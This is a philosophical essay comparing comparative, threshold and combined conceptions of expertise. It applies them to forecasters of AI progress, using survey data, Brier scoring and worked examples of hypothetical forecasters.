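# Comparative and threshold conceptions of expertise, applied to forecasters of AI

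## Experts, domains and the scoring of forecasts

Philosophers of expertise ask what makes someone an expert and how far people outside a field should trust experts in it. The second question matters most when outsiders cannot check the experts' claims themselves, as with forecasts of artificial intelligence. Governments and companies want to know what AI systems will be able to do and by when, and many people offer them forecasts.

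A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, and a large crowd answer a hundred questions about the future of AI. Each question asks which of ten periods an event will fall in, so random guessing would get about ten right. Most of the crowd get around twelve right, and Ines gets thirty. She has beaten nearly everyone but was still wrong on seventy questions. Is she an expert on the future of AI? And when she names a period for the next event, should a listener believe her?

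Suppose a forecaster of AI gets thirty forecasts in a hundred right, and most people get far fewer. She is an expert on a comparative conception of expertise, which requires only that someone be markedly better in a subject than most people. On a threshold conception, an expert must reach a fixed level of competence regardless of how others do, and thirty in a hundred may fall short of it. Several philosophers favour a combined conception that sets both conditions. The choice hardly matters in most subjects, because the people who are much better than most are also competent, but it matters where everyone does badly. A note in *What Do Experts Know?* gives the example of Democritus, who may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, though it does not follow that he was an expert on what matter consists of.

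The listener's problem differs a little from the question of what to call Ines. Her answer is probably false, but it may still be the most likely single answer anyone can offer.

### Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

Many of the forecasts come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the answers that 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues gave in October 2023. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment-processing website, would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. Other questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of that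 by 2047. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the next round of the survey, 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024 gave an even chance by 2042. The 2016 forecast had been 2061.

Some leaders of AI companies forecast much earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count some heads of leading laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years. By AGI they mean, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and people directed and checked it.

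Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers have identified by their record of high accuracy on short-range questions across subjects. Some organisations survey them alongside specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave of a standing survey panel, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made predictions about the arrival of AGI and about AI's effect on society by 2040. They also predicted near-term progress on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

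The newest forecasters are AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in early September 2026 two of them took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Most of what such systems forecast is unrelated to AI. The article mentions stock prices, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and the chart position of a Shakira song.

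People who say they are forecasting AGI may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a laboratory first has a system with a given capability, when that capability enters widely used products, and when it begins to show in productivity or employment. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effect on the economy. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

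### Expert in what, and when

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives violinists and billiards players as examples of experts who do something unusually well. He distinguishes them from cognitive experts, who stand out for what they know and for their ability to work out answers to new questions. Grundmann, in a later chapter with the same main title, says that cognitive experts competently produce judgments. Goldman adds that the line is not sharp, since intellectual work also involves know-how. A forecaster, for example, delivers a judgment, but she needs a practised skill to turn scattered evidence into a sensible probability, and a person can know a great deal about a technology without having that skill. She still belongs with the cognitive experts, because a layperson wants a true answer or a good probability from her.

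Expertise is always expertise in some domain, meaning a subject or set of questions, so who counts as an expert depends on how the domain is defined. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". These respondents may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical influences on the course of AI. Superforecasters have shown forecasting skill but typically lack expertise in AI research. Their records are mostly for events in the near future, and it is unclear whether their skill carries over to forecasts about a technology twenty years from now.

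Even a small change in the type of question can make a forecaster's record a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chances of another, such as how a party's victory would affect the odds of a stock market crash. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse. Specialists consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought that the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. Someone who had seen only the results on traditional questions would have defined the systems' domain of expertise too broadly.

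Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Yet the researchers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap, and note that the questions had different lead-ins. But if both questions describe one event, at least one of the forecasts is badly wrong, and the same pool of people produced both. On this evidence, it would be hard to say that they have mastered the domain of when machines will outdo people at everything, whatever they know about machine learning.

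Expertise is also relative to a time. Grundmann's example is Ptolemy, who was an expert astronomer in his own day but did not know that the earth goes round the sun, which every high school student now knows. Brought into the present unchanged, he would not be an expert, though he could become one. Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*, an entry for a companion to epistemology, add that people can lose expertise as well as gain it. In a fast-moving subject this can happen within a few years. A forecaster who knew the state of AI well in 2023 but has not followed it since can stop being an expert even if everything she knew then is still true, because the questions have changed and other people have learned more.

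### Being an expert and seeming to be one

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe, rightly or wrongly, to be an expert. Reputation is not necessary for expertise, as Grundmann points out, since there are unrecognised geniuses, and it is not sufficient, since there are charlatans. Eder and Brössel give another argument that it is not sufficient. If expertise were just holding the social role of expert, calling someone in that role a fake would be self-contradictory, but people call quacks fakes without contradicting themselves.

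This affects how to read phrases like "expert survey". Grace and colleagues invited people because they had published at certain conferences and in a certain journal, which is decent evidence of competence in research but no evidence of how their earlier predictions turned out. The head of an AI company may deserve her fame for the systems her company has built, yet have an unremarkable forecasting record or none. Someone with an excellent record may be unknown outside a small forecasting website. In each case, the person's standing does not settle the objective question of how good their judgments in the domain are.

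### True beliefs, and enough of them

Goldman's account of objective expertise is truth-linked, or "veritistic" in his term. Whether someone is an expert depends on how many true propositions and how many false ones she believes in the domain. He also allows for degrees of belief, so high confidence in a truth counts in her favour. This is useful for forecasters, who mostly deal in probabilities. Other philosophers tie expertise to understanding or to the possession of evidence. On Grundmann's own account, an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result.

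One complaint against the truth-linked approach is that beliefs are hard to count. Goldman returned to this in a note to *Expertise* (2016), where he conceded the point but observed that it is often perfectly clear that one person has more true beliefs about a matter than another, even when nobody can give the number. It is harder to say which feature of the tally matters.

A high share of true beliefs is not enough to make someone an expert. Suppose Boris considers a hundred questions in a domain, answers only the two easiest, and gets both right. Clara answers all hundred and gets eighty right. Boris has the higher share of true beliefs, but anyone with a question would go to Clara, because Boris has no answer to ninety-eight of the hundred. Grundmann counts it among the platitudes any account of expertise must respect that someone who is reliable because she suspends judgment on nearly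 everything is no expert. Boris lacks what Grundmann, borrowing an idea from Goldman's earlier work, calls epistemic power, the ability to produce many true beliefs. For Grundmann's veritist, an expert must have both epistemic power and reliability.

The same example shows that a definition of expertise cannot simply require experts to have fewer false beliefs than other people. Most laypeople have no opinions about the design of AI chips, and so no false ones, while a specialist who thinks about chips all day will have some. Goldman's note describes an astronomer who has just discovered a planet and believes one false thing about it. Her colleagues, who have never heard of the planet, believe nothing false about it, but she is still the best person to ask about it. Goldman suggests that, for false beliefs, it might be enough to require a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs.

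Having more true beliefs than other people is also not enough to make someone an expert. A gullible person can hold more true beliefs than her sceptical neighbours, because they reject some truths along with the falsehoods, but her gullibility does not make her more competent.

Grundmann objects that a purely truth-linked definition of expertise would count people who borrow their answers as experts. In his example, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers anything Max asks. Max can therefore give true answers to a wide range of mathematical questions. He has reliability and power, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Similarly, a forecaster who copies the current odds from a prediction market every morning will be roughly as accurate as the market but will add nothing to it. This may not harm a layperson who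 only wants the number, but it matters when several forecasters agree and she wants to know whether they reached the same answer independently.

It is less clear that a forecaster must also be able to explain her answers. Grundmann thinks she need not, and cites the mathematician Ramanujan, who saw the correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. Eder and Brössel read the accounts of Ramanujan differently and think he did have the kind of grasp that understanding requires. Whichever reading is right, a record of correct answers can be good evidence of competence even when the reasons for them are obscure.

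### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of saying flatly that something will happen. If an event they gave a 30% chance then happens, they were not exactly wrong. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

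Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model this month, and a 30% chance that an AI system will win a certain contest this year. The company releases the model, so her forecast was off by 0.2, which squares to 0.04. No AI system wins the contest, so that forecast was off by 0.3, which squares to 0.09. Her Brier score is the average of the two squares, 0.065. If both outcomes had been reversed, the squares would have been 0.64 and 0.49, and her score 0.565.

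A forecaster who says 50% every time has a gap of 0.5 whatever happens, and so scores 0.25. She is being cautious in the way Boris is. Suspending judgment adds nothing to a count of false beliefs, but here she scores much worse than anyone who knows something and says so. She still scores better than people who are confidently mistaken, which is why the forecaster in the second version of the example would have done better to have no opinion.

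Scores mean little without some idea of how hard the questions were. The simplest guide is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen, used as the forecast for each of them. If one event in ten of a certain kind occurs, a person who always says 10% will get an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything that distinguishes one case from another, so a score of 0.09 on those questions is no achievement. A Brier score also covers only the questions that someone answered, so a forecaster who picks the easy ones can look better than a rival who answers them all.

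Forecasts have one large advantage as evidence of expertise because, as Grundmann notes, a prediction that only specialists can assess today may be one that anybody can check later, such as whether a comet will be visible on a given night. This works well enough for short-term questions about AI. On long-term questions, Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts, without which nobody can compare stated probabilities with outcomes. The researchers' forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 cannot be scored until the machines arrive or the year ends. Treated as a single yes-or-no question, it will then receive a Brier score of 0.25 either way.

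## Expertise as being better than most people

Philosophers who hold the comparative conception have worded the comparison differently, and the wording decides several of the awkward cases.

### Two definitions

In *Expertise*, Goldman starts from experts' ability to help people, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. He then asks what an expert must have in her head to do this. His first answer, TL1, is that someone is an expert about a domain if and only if she has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. TL1 sets no fixed level that an expert must reach, though he goes on to consider adding one.

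Coady (2012), in *What to Believe Now*, says that being an expert on a subject just means having "a significantly greater store of accurate information about it than most people". Coady requires a significant margin, whereas any margin is enough under TL1. He also drops TL1's condition about false beliefs, under which the astronomer with one false belief about her new planet would not be an expert.

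### Coady's case against a bar

Goldman had argued in 2001 that someone who only slightly outdoes a badly misinformed public is not an expert from "a God's-eye point of view". Coady answers that people who are significantly better informed than most of their community are experts, whether or not they are well informed from that point of view. His reason has to do with what experts are for:

1. The role of an expert is to be someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers to their questions.
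2. A person who is significantly better informed than most of her community can fill that role there.
3. She can fill it even if she is badly informed by some outside standard.
4. So nobody has to reach a fixed level of knowledge to be an expert.

Coady states the first premise almost in these words, and his claim about communities needs the other two.

Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, supports the comparative view with the case of Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook and watched the healer's treatments carefully, and she disputes what he says. She knows far too little to count as a medical expert in the wider world, but she can give her neighbours true beliefs about medicine that they would not otherwise get. Croce argues that if the point of experts is to help laypeople, it makes no sense to deny that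 Emma is an expert.

Emma's case supports less than it first appears to, because she got her answers from a medical textbook and most are presumably true. She would fail a threshold set at the level of a trained doctor but might pass a modest one. Someone like Ines, who gets thirty forecasts in a hundred right when the crowd gets twelve, is a harder case. Laypeople can consult her, but they will usually get an inaccurate answer. Premise 3 holds for her only if "accurate" means more accurate than the answer the layperson would otherwise have had.

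A defender of Coady can say that this is what it means, and it is a sensible thing for a layperson to want. But then it is hard to see why an expert must be better than *most* people. Croce gives the example of a grandmother, Loren, who has a vague idea of how fish breathe and explains it to a grandson who has none. She gives him better answers than he had, but she is no expert on fish. Croce concludes that helping laypeople cannot define an expert, and he prefers to define experts by their capacity to contribute to the progress of their discipline. He therefore supports Coady only conditionally, holding that *if* the job of experts is to help laypeople, they do not need to reach a bar. Coady's defender could reply that an expert must be useful to laypeople in general, and Loren is useful only to small children. That would explain "most people" without a bar.

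### Better than whom

Goldman lists several groups one might compare a candidate with: everyone in the world, everyone who has ever lived, or only the people in her own society and time. He thinks there is no clear-cut answer about which group to use, and that speakers choose one as they go. Coady compares the candidate with her community, so on his view Emma is an expert among the faith healer's followers but would not be one on the staff of a hospital.

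Whether a forecaster of AI counts as an expert can depend on the comparison group. A machine-learning researcher may forecast benchmark results far better than the general public but be only average among colleagues who follow the subject every day. She is an expert relative to the public but not to her colleagues, and a newspaper that calls her an expert rarely says which group it means.

Eder and Brössel raise the case of an educated adult in a population with many children. He does better than most people around him in nearly every subject, but it seems silly to call him an expert in all of them. Comparing him only with other adults would avoid this, but it is a little awkward for anyone who has relied on Emma's case, because the children are as much the adult's community as the followers are Emma's. The defender could accept that the adult is an expert for the children, but it seems better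 to limit the comparison class to people who have had a fair chance to learn the subject. Emma's neighbours are adults who could have read the textbook, so she still counts as an expert and the educated adult does not. The case shows that the comparison class must be chosen with some care, but it is not a further objection to the conception.

### When there are no laypeople

The philosopher Jamie Watson has a more troublesome case for comparative definitions. In *The Trouble with Expertise*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he imagines that an asteroid leaves alive only the most competent toxicologists. His friend Scott, who is one of them, is now no better at toxicology than anyone else, so on a comparative definition he is no longer an expert. That seems wrong, and Watson thinks Scott is still an expert toxicologist. He concludes that expertise depends more on the state of the field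 than on how many people someone outdoes.

One reply is to keep the dead in the comparison class. Scott is still much better at toxicology than most people who have ever lived, and Goldman's list allows for a class of that kind. But if the class never changes, the standard doesn't either, and every survivor could become better, by the required margin, than the people who lived before the asteroid. The defender has then accepted a threshold, although a low one, while still calling it a comparison.

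The other reply is to accept the result. A man who is tall in one country may not be tall in another, though his height is the same. Similarly, Scott keeps his skill but loses his status as an expert, which depended on other people. This reply fits Coady's view, since a world without laypeople has nobody for an expert to advise. It fits Goldman's view less well, because Goldman requires only the capacity to help laypeople, and Scott could still help one if there were any.

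The result looks less strange in a milder case. Suppose the crowd improves from twelve right answers in a hundred to twenty-eight, while Ines stays at thirty. She is as good as before, but a listener now gains almost nothing by asking her rather than somebody else. Saying that she is no longer an expert tells the listener this, which they would want to know.

Eder and Brössel also mention a possible domain in which there is nothing left to discover and everybody understands everything. Perhaps everyone in it is an expert. Goldman gives a real example, suggesting that most native speakers of English may be experts about English even if they do not know it markedly better than other native speakers. A defender of the comparative view can answer Goldman by widening the comparison class, because native speakers know far more English than most people in the world. Widening the class does not help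 with a subject that everyone has mastered, so there the defender has to say that everybody is competent and nobody is an expert. Grundmann agrees, since he thinks that being better than laypeople is part of what the word means. Ordinary usage seems to support him, as few people would call a normal adult an expert at counting to ten.

Adding a threshold to the comparative condition does not help with these two cases, because the combined conception still requires experts to be better than most people. Only a threshold conception with no comparative condition counts the surviving toxicologists, and everyone in the fully mastered domain, as experts.

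### By how much

Watson gives another example, a schoolteacher who knows basic first aid. She may be better at it than anyone in her school, and perhaps than anyone in her city, but that does not obviously make her a medical expert. Widening the comparison class does not exclude her, because she probably knows more about treating injuries than most people in the world. But she is only a little ahead of them, and TL1 does not say how far ahead an expert must be.

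Eder and Brössel point out that if any lead over most people is enough, 49% of the population would be experts in many subjects. In a ranking of a hundred people with no ties, the person in forty-ninth place is better than fifty-one others, so she and everyone above her qualify. Goldman had already proposed in 2001 that "the vast majority" would be a better phrase than "most people". If an expert must be better than ninety-five of the hundred, only the top five qualify. The 49% result therefore refutes only the literal wording of TL1, not the conception behind it.

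Raising the proportion of people an expert must outperform is not quite enough. A forecaster could do better than ninety-nine people in a hundred by getting thirteen questions right where they all get twelve. The size of the gap also matters, and Coady's "significantly" covers this. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, sets a stricter standard, on which experts have far greater capacities or far more evidence than non-experts, or both, and are significantly more reliable as a result.

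Once the definition includes a margin, Goldman's example of a person who does slightly better than a misinformed public is a much weaker objection to Coady. Goldman says that this person, Jones, has merely avoided a few falsehoods that most people believe. But Jones also fails Coady's test, because his lead is too small. To show that an expert must also meet a threshold, Goldman needs someone like Ines, who is far ahead of everyone else and still does badly.

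Forecasters can also outscore most people by luck. Suppose ten thousand people each have a 12% chance of getting any one of a hundred independent questions right. Most will get about twelve right, but about 150 will get twenty or more through luck alone. Those 150 would not be experts, since they are no more competent than the rest. A score of thirty would be much better evidence of greater competence, because the chance that even one of the ten thousand would reach it is only a little over one in a hundred. The comparative conception is about competence, so a better score counts only if it is good evidence of greater competence. How much better the score must be depends on the number of questions and the number of people competing.

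### Better at what

On Coady's account, whether someone is an expert depends on how their store of accurate information compares with most people's. Croce objects to this kind of account with the example of Denny, a ski instructor who wants to help his brother cheat on a licensing exam in physiology. Denny memorises the answers to all ten thousand multiple-choice questions that could appear on the exam. He now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he still isn't an expert in it.

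Croce thinks that Denny lacks understanding, and that an expert must understand the domain better than most people do. Comparing people on their ability to answer new questions as well would be a smaller change, and would also exclude Denny, who could not answer ten new questions if the examiners wrote them. Goldman already counted this ability as part of expertise in 2001. Eder and Brössel worry that some domains may offer no new questions, and mention the writings of Roman emperors. But even there, somebody may find a manuscript and need to know who wrote it.

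Almost every forecasting question is new in the relevant sense, since nobody can look up next year's answer. The comparison for a forecaster of AI therefore should not measure how much she knows about today's systems, as Coady's definition would. It also matters which questions she can answer. Goldman concedes in a note that TL1 ought to cover only propositions important for understanding the domain, and that he knows no easy way to say which those are. Without such a limit, a person who could reliably predict the version numbers of new models might count as an expert on the future of AI.

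Grundmann gives the example of Ben, a gullible person with sceptical neighbours. Suppose a hundred claims about AI are going around, of which sixty are true. Ben believes all hundred, while each of his neighbours accepts only twenty, nineteen of which are true. Ben has sixty true beliefs to each neighbour's nineteen, so he is an expert on a definition based only on the number of true beliefs. As Grundmann says, the sceptics would then have to treat him as one even if they knew how he had come by his beliefs, though they would have no good reason to trust him.

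TL1 excludes Ben, who has forty false beliefs while each of his neighbours has one, but the clause that excludes him also excludes the astronomer. Grundmann's own solution is to compare people on epistemic power and reliability together. Ben has more power than his neighbours but less reliability, and it remains unclear how to weigh the two.

For forecasts that state probabilities, the Brier score already weighs true beliefs against false ones. If Ben gives every claim a probability of 100%, he is off by 1 on forty of them and scores 0.40. If each neighbour gives 100% to the twenty claims she accepts and 50% to the rest, she scores 0.21. Lower scores are better, so Ben does much worse than his sceptical neighbours. For forecasters, Grundmann's case therefore shows what to compare. It refutes only the view that expertise is a matter of how many truths a person believes, which a defender of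 the comparative conception need not hold.

### Where the comparative conception finds experts

The main attraction of the comparative conception is that it allows for experts in any domain where people differ enough in competence, however hard the domain is. It doesn't require a fixed level of competence, and Goldman admits that it is very unclear where such a level should lie. We can identify experts by putting the same questions to many people and seeing whether some do markedly better than the rest. If some do, a layperson has a reason to prefer their answers, even on a subject where the best answers are often wrong.

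Coady thinks some subjects have no experts. He argues that there cannot be moral experts, because morality is "too vast and amorphous" for anyone to be significantly better informed about it than most people, and he says something similar about science as a whole. Alexandra (2014), in a review that shares the title of Coady's book, *What to Believe Now*, objects that this reasoning would also rule out experts in history, geography and law. Alexandra adds that a widely read and morally sensitive historian would know more moral truths than most people, and so would be a moral expert by Coady's own definition.

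The future of AI is also a vast subject, covering chip supply, research methods, politics and the labour market. A forecaster could be far better than most people at predicting a new model's abilities but no better at predicting its effect on employment. On Coady's reasoning, she is an expert on what new models will be able to do, and nobody is an expert on the future of AI as a whole. If Alexandra is right, someone who predicted markedly better than most people across the whole subject would be an expert on all of it, and only forecasting records could show whether such a person exists.

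## Expertise as being good enough

Goldman and Grundmann think too many people qualify as experts under the comparative conception, so they add a threshold. A threshold can supplement the comparison or replace it, and these are different views.

### With and without the comparison

Most philosophers who set a threshold for expertise also keep the comparison. In 2001 Goldman called expertise "largely a comparative matter" but not wholly one, because an expert must also possess a substantial body of truths. His later definition, TL2, keeps TL1's comparison of true and false beliefs and adds that an expert must have a very substantial absolute number of true beliefs. Grundmann's similar definition, VA4, requires an expert to be more competent than the majority at the time and also sufficiently competent, where competence combines reliability with the ability to answer many questions. He rejects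 VA4 because it would make Max, who gets all his mathematics from a friend, an expert mathematician, but his replacement definition still includes a threshold.

Goldman also considers keeping the threshold and dropping the comparison with other people. On this view, anyone who meets a high enough threshold for believing truths and avoiding errors is an expert, even if nearly everyone meets it. Most native speakers of English would therefore be experts on English. Goldman does not insist on this view, and suggests that people use different criteria for "expert" in different contexts.

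Suppose, just for illustration, that the bar for forecasters is fifty right answers in a hundred. The conceptions then give these verdicts:

| Forecaster's score | Most people's score | Comparative | Threshold | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | expert | not an expert | not an expert |
| 80 | 80 | not an expert | expert | not an expert |
| 80 | 12 | expert | expert | expert |

The threshold and combined conceptions of expertise give different results only where most people do well. An argument for a minimum standard that relies on cases where everyone does badly therefore supports both equally.

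TL2 can count a poor forecaster as an expert, because it sets a threshold for the number of true beliefs rather than the share of beliefs that are true. If Ines and the crowd answer ten thousand questions at their usual rates, she will have three thousand true beliefs, which sounds very substantial. She will also have seven thousand false ones, but a typical member of the crowd will have 8,800. She therefore satisfies both clauses and is an expert under TL2, although she is wrong seven times in ten. A definition that excludes her has to set the threshold for how often she is right, as Grundmann's does.

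### Jones and the planet

Goldman's original argument for a bar is the case of Jones:

1. Most people are full of false beliefs about a subject, and Jones does slightly better because he avoids a few of their errors.
2. If expertise were wholly comparative, Jones would be an expert.
3. Jones is not an expert.
4. So expertise is not wholly comparative, and an expert must also reach some fixed level.

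Coady requires experts to have a significant lead, so his definition already excludes Jones. Premise 2 is therefore false of that definition, and the case shows only that a small lead is not enough.

Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?* considers a much stricter comparison, a rank at the 99.99th percentile or higher, which would exclude people who have only taken a college chemistry class. Even that rank may not be enough when everyone in the comparison is poorly informed, which is the point of the note about Democritus.

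If Jones had an enormous lead and were still mostly wrong, premise 3 would be much less obvious. Some would call Democritus an expert on matter by the standards of his day, and others would call him an ignorant man who guessed well. Goldman's only reason for premise 3 is that an expert needs a substantial body of truths, which a defender of the comparative conception denies.

Grundmann offers a different example, the phrenologist Franz Gall, who judged people's personalities from the shape of their skulls. Grundmann thinks a threshold explains why Gall was never an expert, although Ptolemy was one in his time. But skull shape is no guide to personality, so Gall's method presumably made him no better at judging it than his neighbours. If so, a comparative conception already excludes him, without a threshold.

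Goldman's later argument returns to the astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet. This time she has only three beliefs about it, all true:

1. The astronomer has three true beliefs about the planet, and almost everyone else has none.
2. So she has more true beliefs about it than most people, and no more false ones.
3. It is doubtful that she is an expert on the planet, because a handful of truths is not enough.
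4. So an expert must have some absolute quantity of true beliefs.

Coady could answer that three truths are not a *significantly* greater store than none. This reply works, but it concedes to Goldman that expertise requires some minimum level of knowledge. Any definition that demands a minimum lead also sets a minimum level, since nobody can be eighteen right answers ahead of the crowd without having at least eighteen. That level may be far below what anyone would call competence, but the planet case doesn't require a higher one.

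The astronomer example also supports the wrong kind of threshold for Ines, a minimum number of beliefs rather than a minimum rate of accuracy. The astronomer says very little and is always right, while Ines says a great deal and is usually wrong. Agreeing that three beliefs are too few doesn't give a reader any reason to think that thirty right answers in a hundred are too few.

Even premise 3 is open to doubt on Goldman's own account. In 2001 he counted knowing how to get answers from outside equipment or data banks as part of expertise. If someone asks whether the planet has a moon, the astronomer may be able to find out with her telescope, and most people could not.

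### Experts as people to defer to

Grundmann's main argument is better suited to forecasters, because it concerns how often someone is right. He starts from what he takes to be a platitude about experts, that a layperson should treat them as authorities:

1. A layperson who has identified someone as an expert is justified in deferring to any of that person's judgments in the domain, whatever other reasons the layperson has.
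2. Without a bar, an expert might be only slightly more competent than an extremely incompetent majority, and so be right less than half the time.
3. A layperson is not justified in deferring to someone who is right less than half the time.
4. So an expert must be sufficiently competent, as well as more competent than most.

Ines is far ahead of the crowd but still right less than half the time, so a large lead doesn't help here as it did with Jones.

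Premise 3 is clearly true for yes-or-no questions. Someone who gets forty in a hundred of those right does worse than a coin toss, and a layperson would do better to believe the opposite of whatever he says. Even Coady could not recommend deferring to him, however badly the crowd did. With ten periods to choose from, thirty right answers in a hundred is three times better than guessing. A layperson who accepted Ines's answer outright would still believe something that is probably false, so premise 3 holds for her too. But a layperson who had to bet on one period should bet on the one she names. If Ines instead gives that period a 30% chance, the layperson would be deferring to a probability, and it is no longer clear what "right less than half the time" means.

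Premise 1 is easier to reject. Grundmann admits in a note that it is somewhat controversial, since Lackey regards experts as advisers whose opinions are strong evidence, not as authorities. Coady doesn't need it, because people can ask someone a question without letting the answer override everything else they know. If "expert" means someone to defer to, the bar follows almost at once, but a person who uses the word in Coady's way has no reason to accept that meaning.

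There are also experts whom nobody should defer to. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, points out that a person who misuses their competence may still be an expert yet lack authority. Grundmann agrees that laypeople should not follow a dishonest or biased person, even one with expertise in the domain. Premise 1 therefore needs an exception for dishonesty, and it is hard to see why it couldn't also have one for incompetence. The rule would then be to defer to experts unless they are dishonest or too often wrong. This keeps Grundmann's bar but puts it in the rule for deference, so Ines can be an expert to whom laypeople should not defer.

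Croce's view is close to this. He argues that experts whose job is to help laypeople need not meet a minimum level, but he assumes one for epistemic authorities, the people from whom someone less reliable can learn. Otherwise a reckless person could be an authority for somebody even more reckless. Croce adds that the minimum for authority is arguably lower than the minimum for expertise. If he is right, an argument from authority can justify only the lower minimum.

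Grundmann can reply that a definition of "expert" isn't much use to a layperson if it leaves open whether to believe experts. This is fair, but his own threshold also leaves a good deal open. Someone who is right 80 times in 100 would presumably be competent enough, yet a layperson who always defers to her will believe something false on about one question in five, without knowing which. A threshold limits how often this happens, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

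### How high, and measured how

Goldman conceded from the start that there is "great vagueness" in setting the bar. He later declined to make it precise, arguing that "expert" is a vague word and an account of it should be about as vague. This seems right as far as it goes. Coady's "significantly" is vague too, and we don't need an exact bar to see that a hospital physician is above it and Emma's faith healer is below it.

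A vague threshold for expertise does more harm when the people being judged are borderline cases. Suppose the best forecasters of AI answered 55 of 100 questions correctly. AI forecasting would have experts if the threshold were 50 but none if it were 60, and the ordinary meaning of "expert" doesn't settle which to use. People could then choose the threshold according to whether they wanted to trust the forecasters.

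Eder and Brössel raise the more basic objection that it is hard to see how to quantify what someone has achieved in a domain. They ask how much of all the possible knowledge about physics a person needs in order to be an expert on it. If experts had to know some minimum number of truths, very small subjects, such as the rules of a simple board game, would have no experts even if somebody knew everything about them. Requiring a minimum share of the truths instead would mean counting all the truths about the subject.

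The difficulty of measuring knowledge is a bigger problem for threshold conceptions of expertise than for comparative ones. It can be clear that one person knows more than another without measuring how much either knows, but saying that someone knows enough requires a standard to compare her knowledge with.

Examiners deal with this by choosing a set of questions and a pass mark. That works poorly if candidates can learn the answers beforehand, as Denny the ski instructor did, but nobody can learn the answers to questions about the future beforehand. Forecasting questions also come with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The objection is therefore weaker for forecasters than for physicists. It still applies, though, because scores depend on how hard the questions are, and a pass mark means little until somebody has chosen the questions.

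### A bar for each period

Great scientists of the past pose a problem for any conception of expertise that sets a threshold of true beliefs. Watson's *Expertise and Cognition* notes that contemporary physicists think a substantial portion of what Copernicus, Kepler and Newton believed was false. Because the truths of physics haven't changed, beliefs that fall short of the threshold today also fell short then, so such a conception can't count these men as experts in their own day but not now. In a passage quoted in Ferreira Filho's *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, Watson extends this point to the present. He argues that if physicists two hundred years from now show that today's physicists are wrong, then today's physicists are not experts either.

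One reply is that the answer depends on which beliefs one counts. Newton was wrong about the nature of space and time, but his theory still predicts very well where Mars will be next month. Judged on questions of that kind, he is well above any reasonable threshold for expertise, today as much as in his own time.

Another reply, using the combined conception, is to set the bar low enough for Ptolemy to reach and also require experts to be far ahead of other people. Ptolemy was an expert in his time because he met both conditions. Today he would still be above the bar, but he would not be an expert because he would be behind every high school student. A threshold conception without a comparison can't give both results. If its bar is low enough for Ptolemy, today's high school students are all expert astronomers, and if it is high enough to exclude them, Ptolemy never was one.

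Watson prefers to let the threshold vary with the period. According to Eder and Brössel, he proposes that Newton and Copernicus were above the threshold of their time. Almassi, reviewing a book by Watson, describes his view as requiring a high level of understanding and performance in the activities distinctive of a domain's practitioners in a given era. Expertise on this view doesn't depend on having true beliefs, so Watson calls the proponents of miasma theory, who thought that bad air from decomposing matter caused disease, "experts, to be sure".

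But a comparative definition gives the same verdict on Newton without any bar. *Expertise Explained* (Miranda Vilchis 2025) defines expertise as carrying out the characteristic tasks of a domain better than other people, and distinguishes kinds of expertise by who those people are. A school's champion sprinter is an expert of the high-school kind. Newton is a seventeenth-century expert physicist, and would still be one if he visited the present. If a comparison with contemporaries is enough, it is unclear what a bar that changes with the period adds, and whether it is still a fixed level in any interesting sense.

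Whether a threshold that changes over time is absolute or comparative depends on how people set it. Suppose athletics officials revise the qualifying time for the hundred metres every ten years. If they revise it because tracks and shoes have improved, it is still an absolute standard, since in a given year every runner might meet it, or none. If they set it each time at the time of the tenth-fastest runner, it is a comparative standard even though they state it in seconds, since about ten people will always qualify, even when all the runners are slow.

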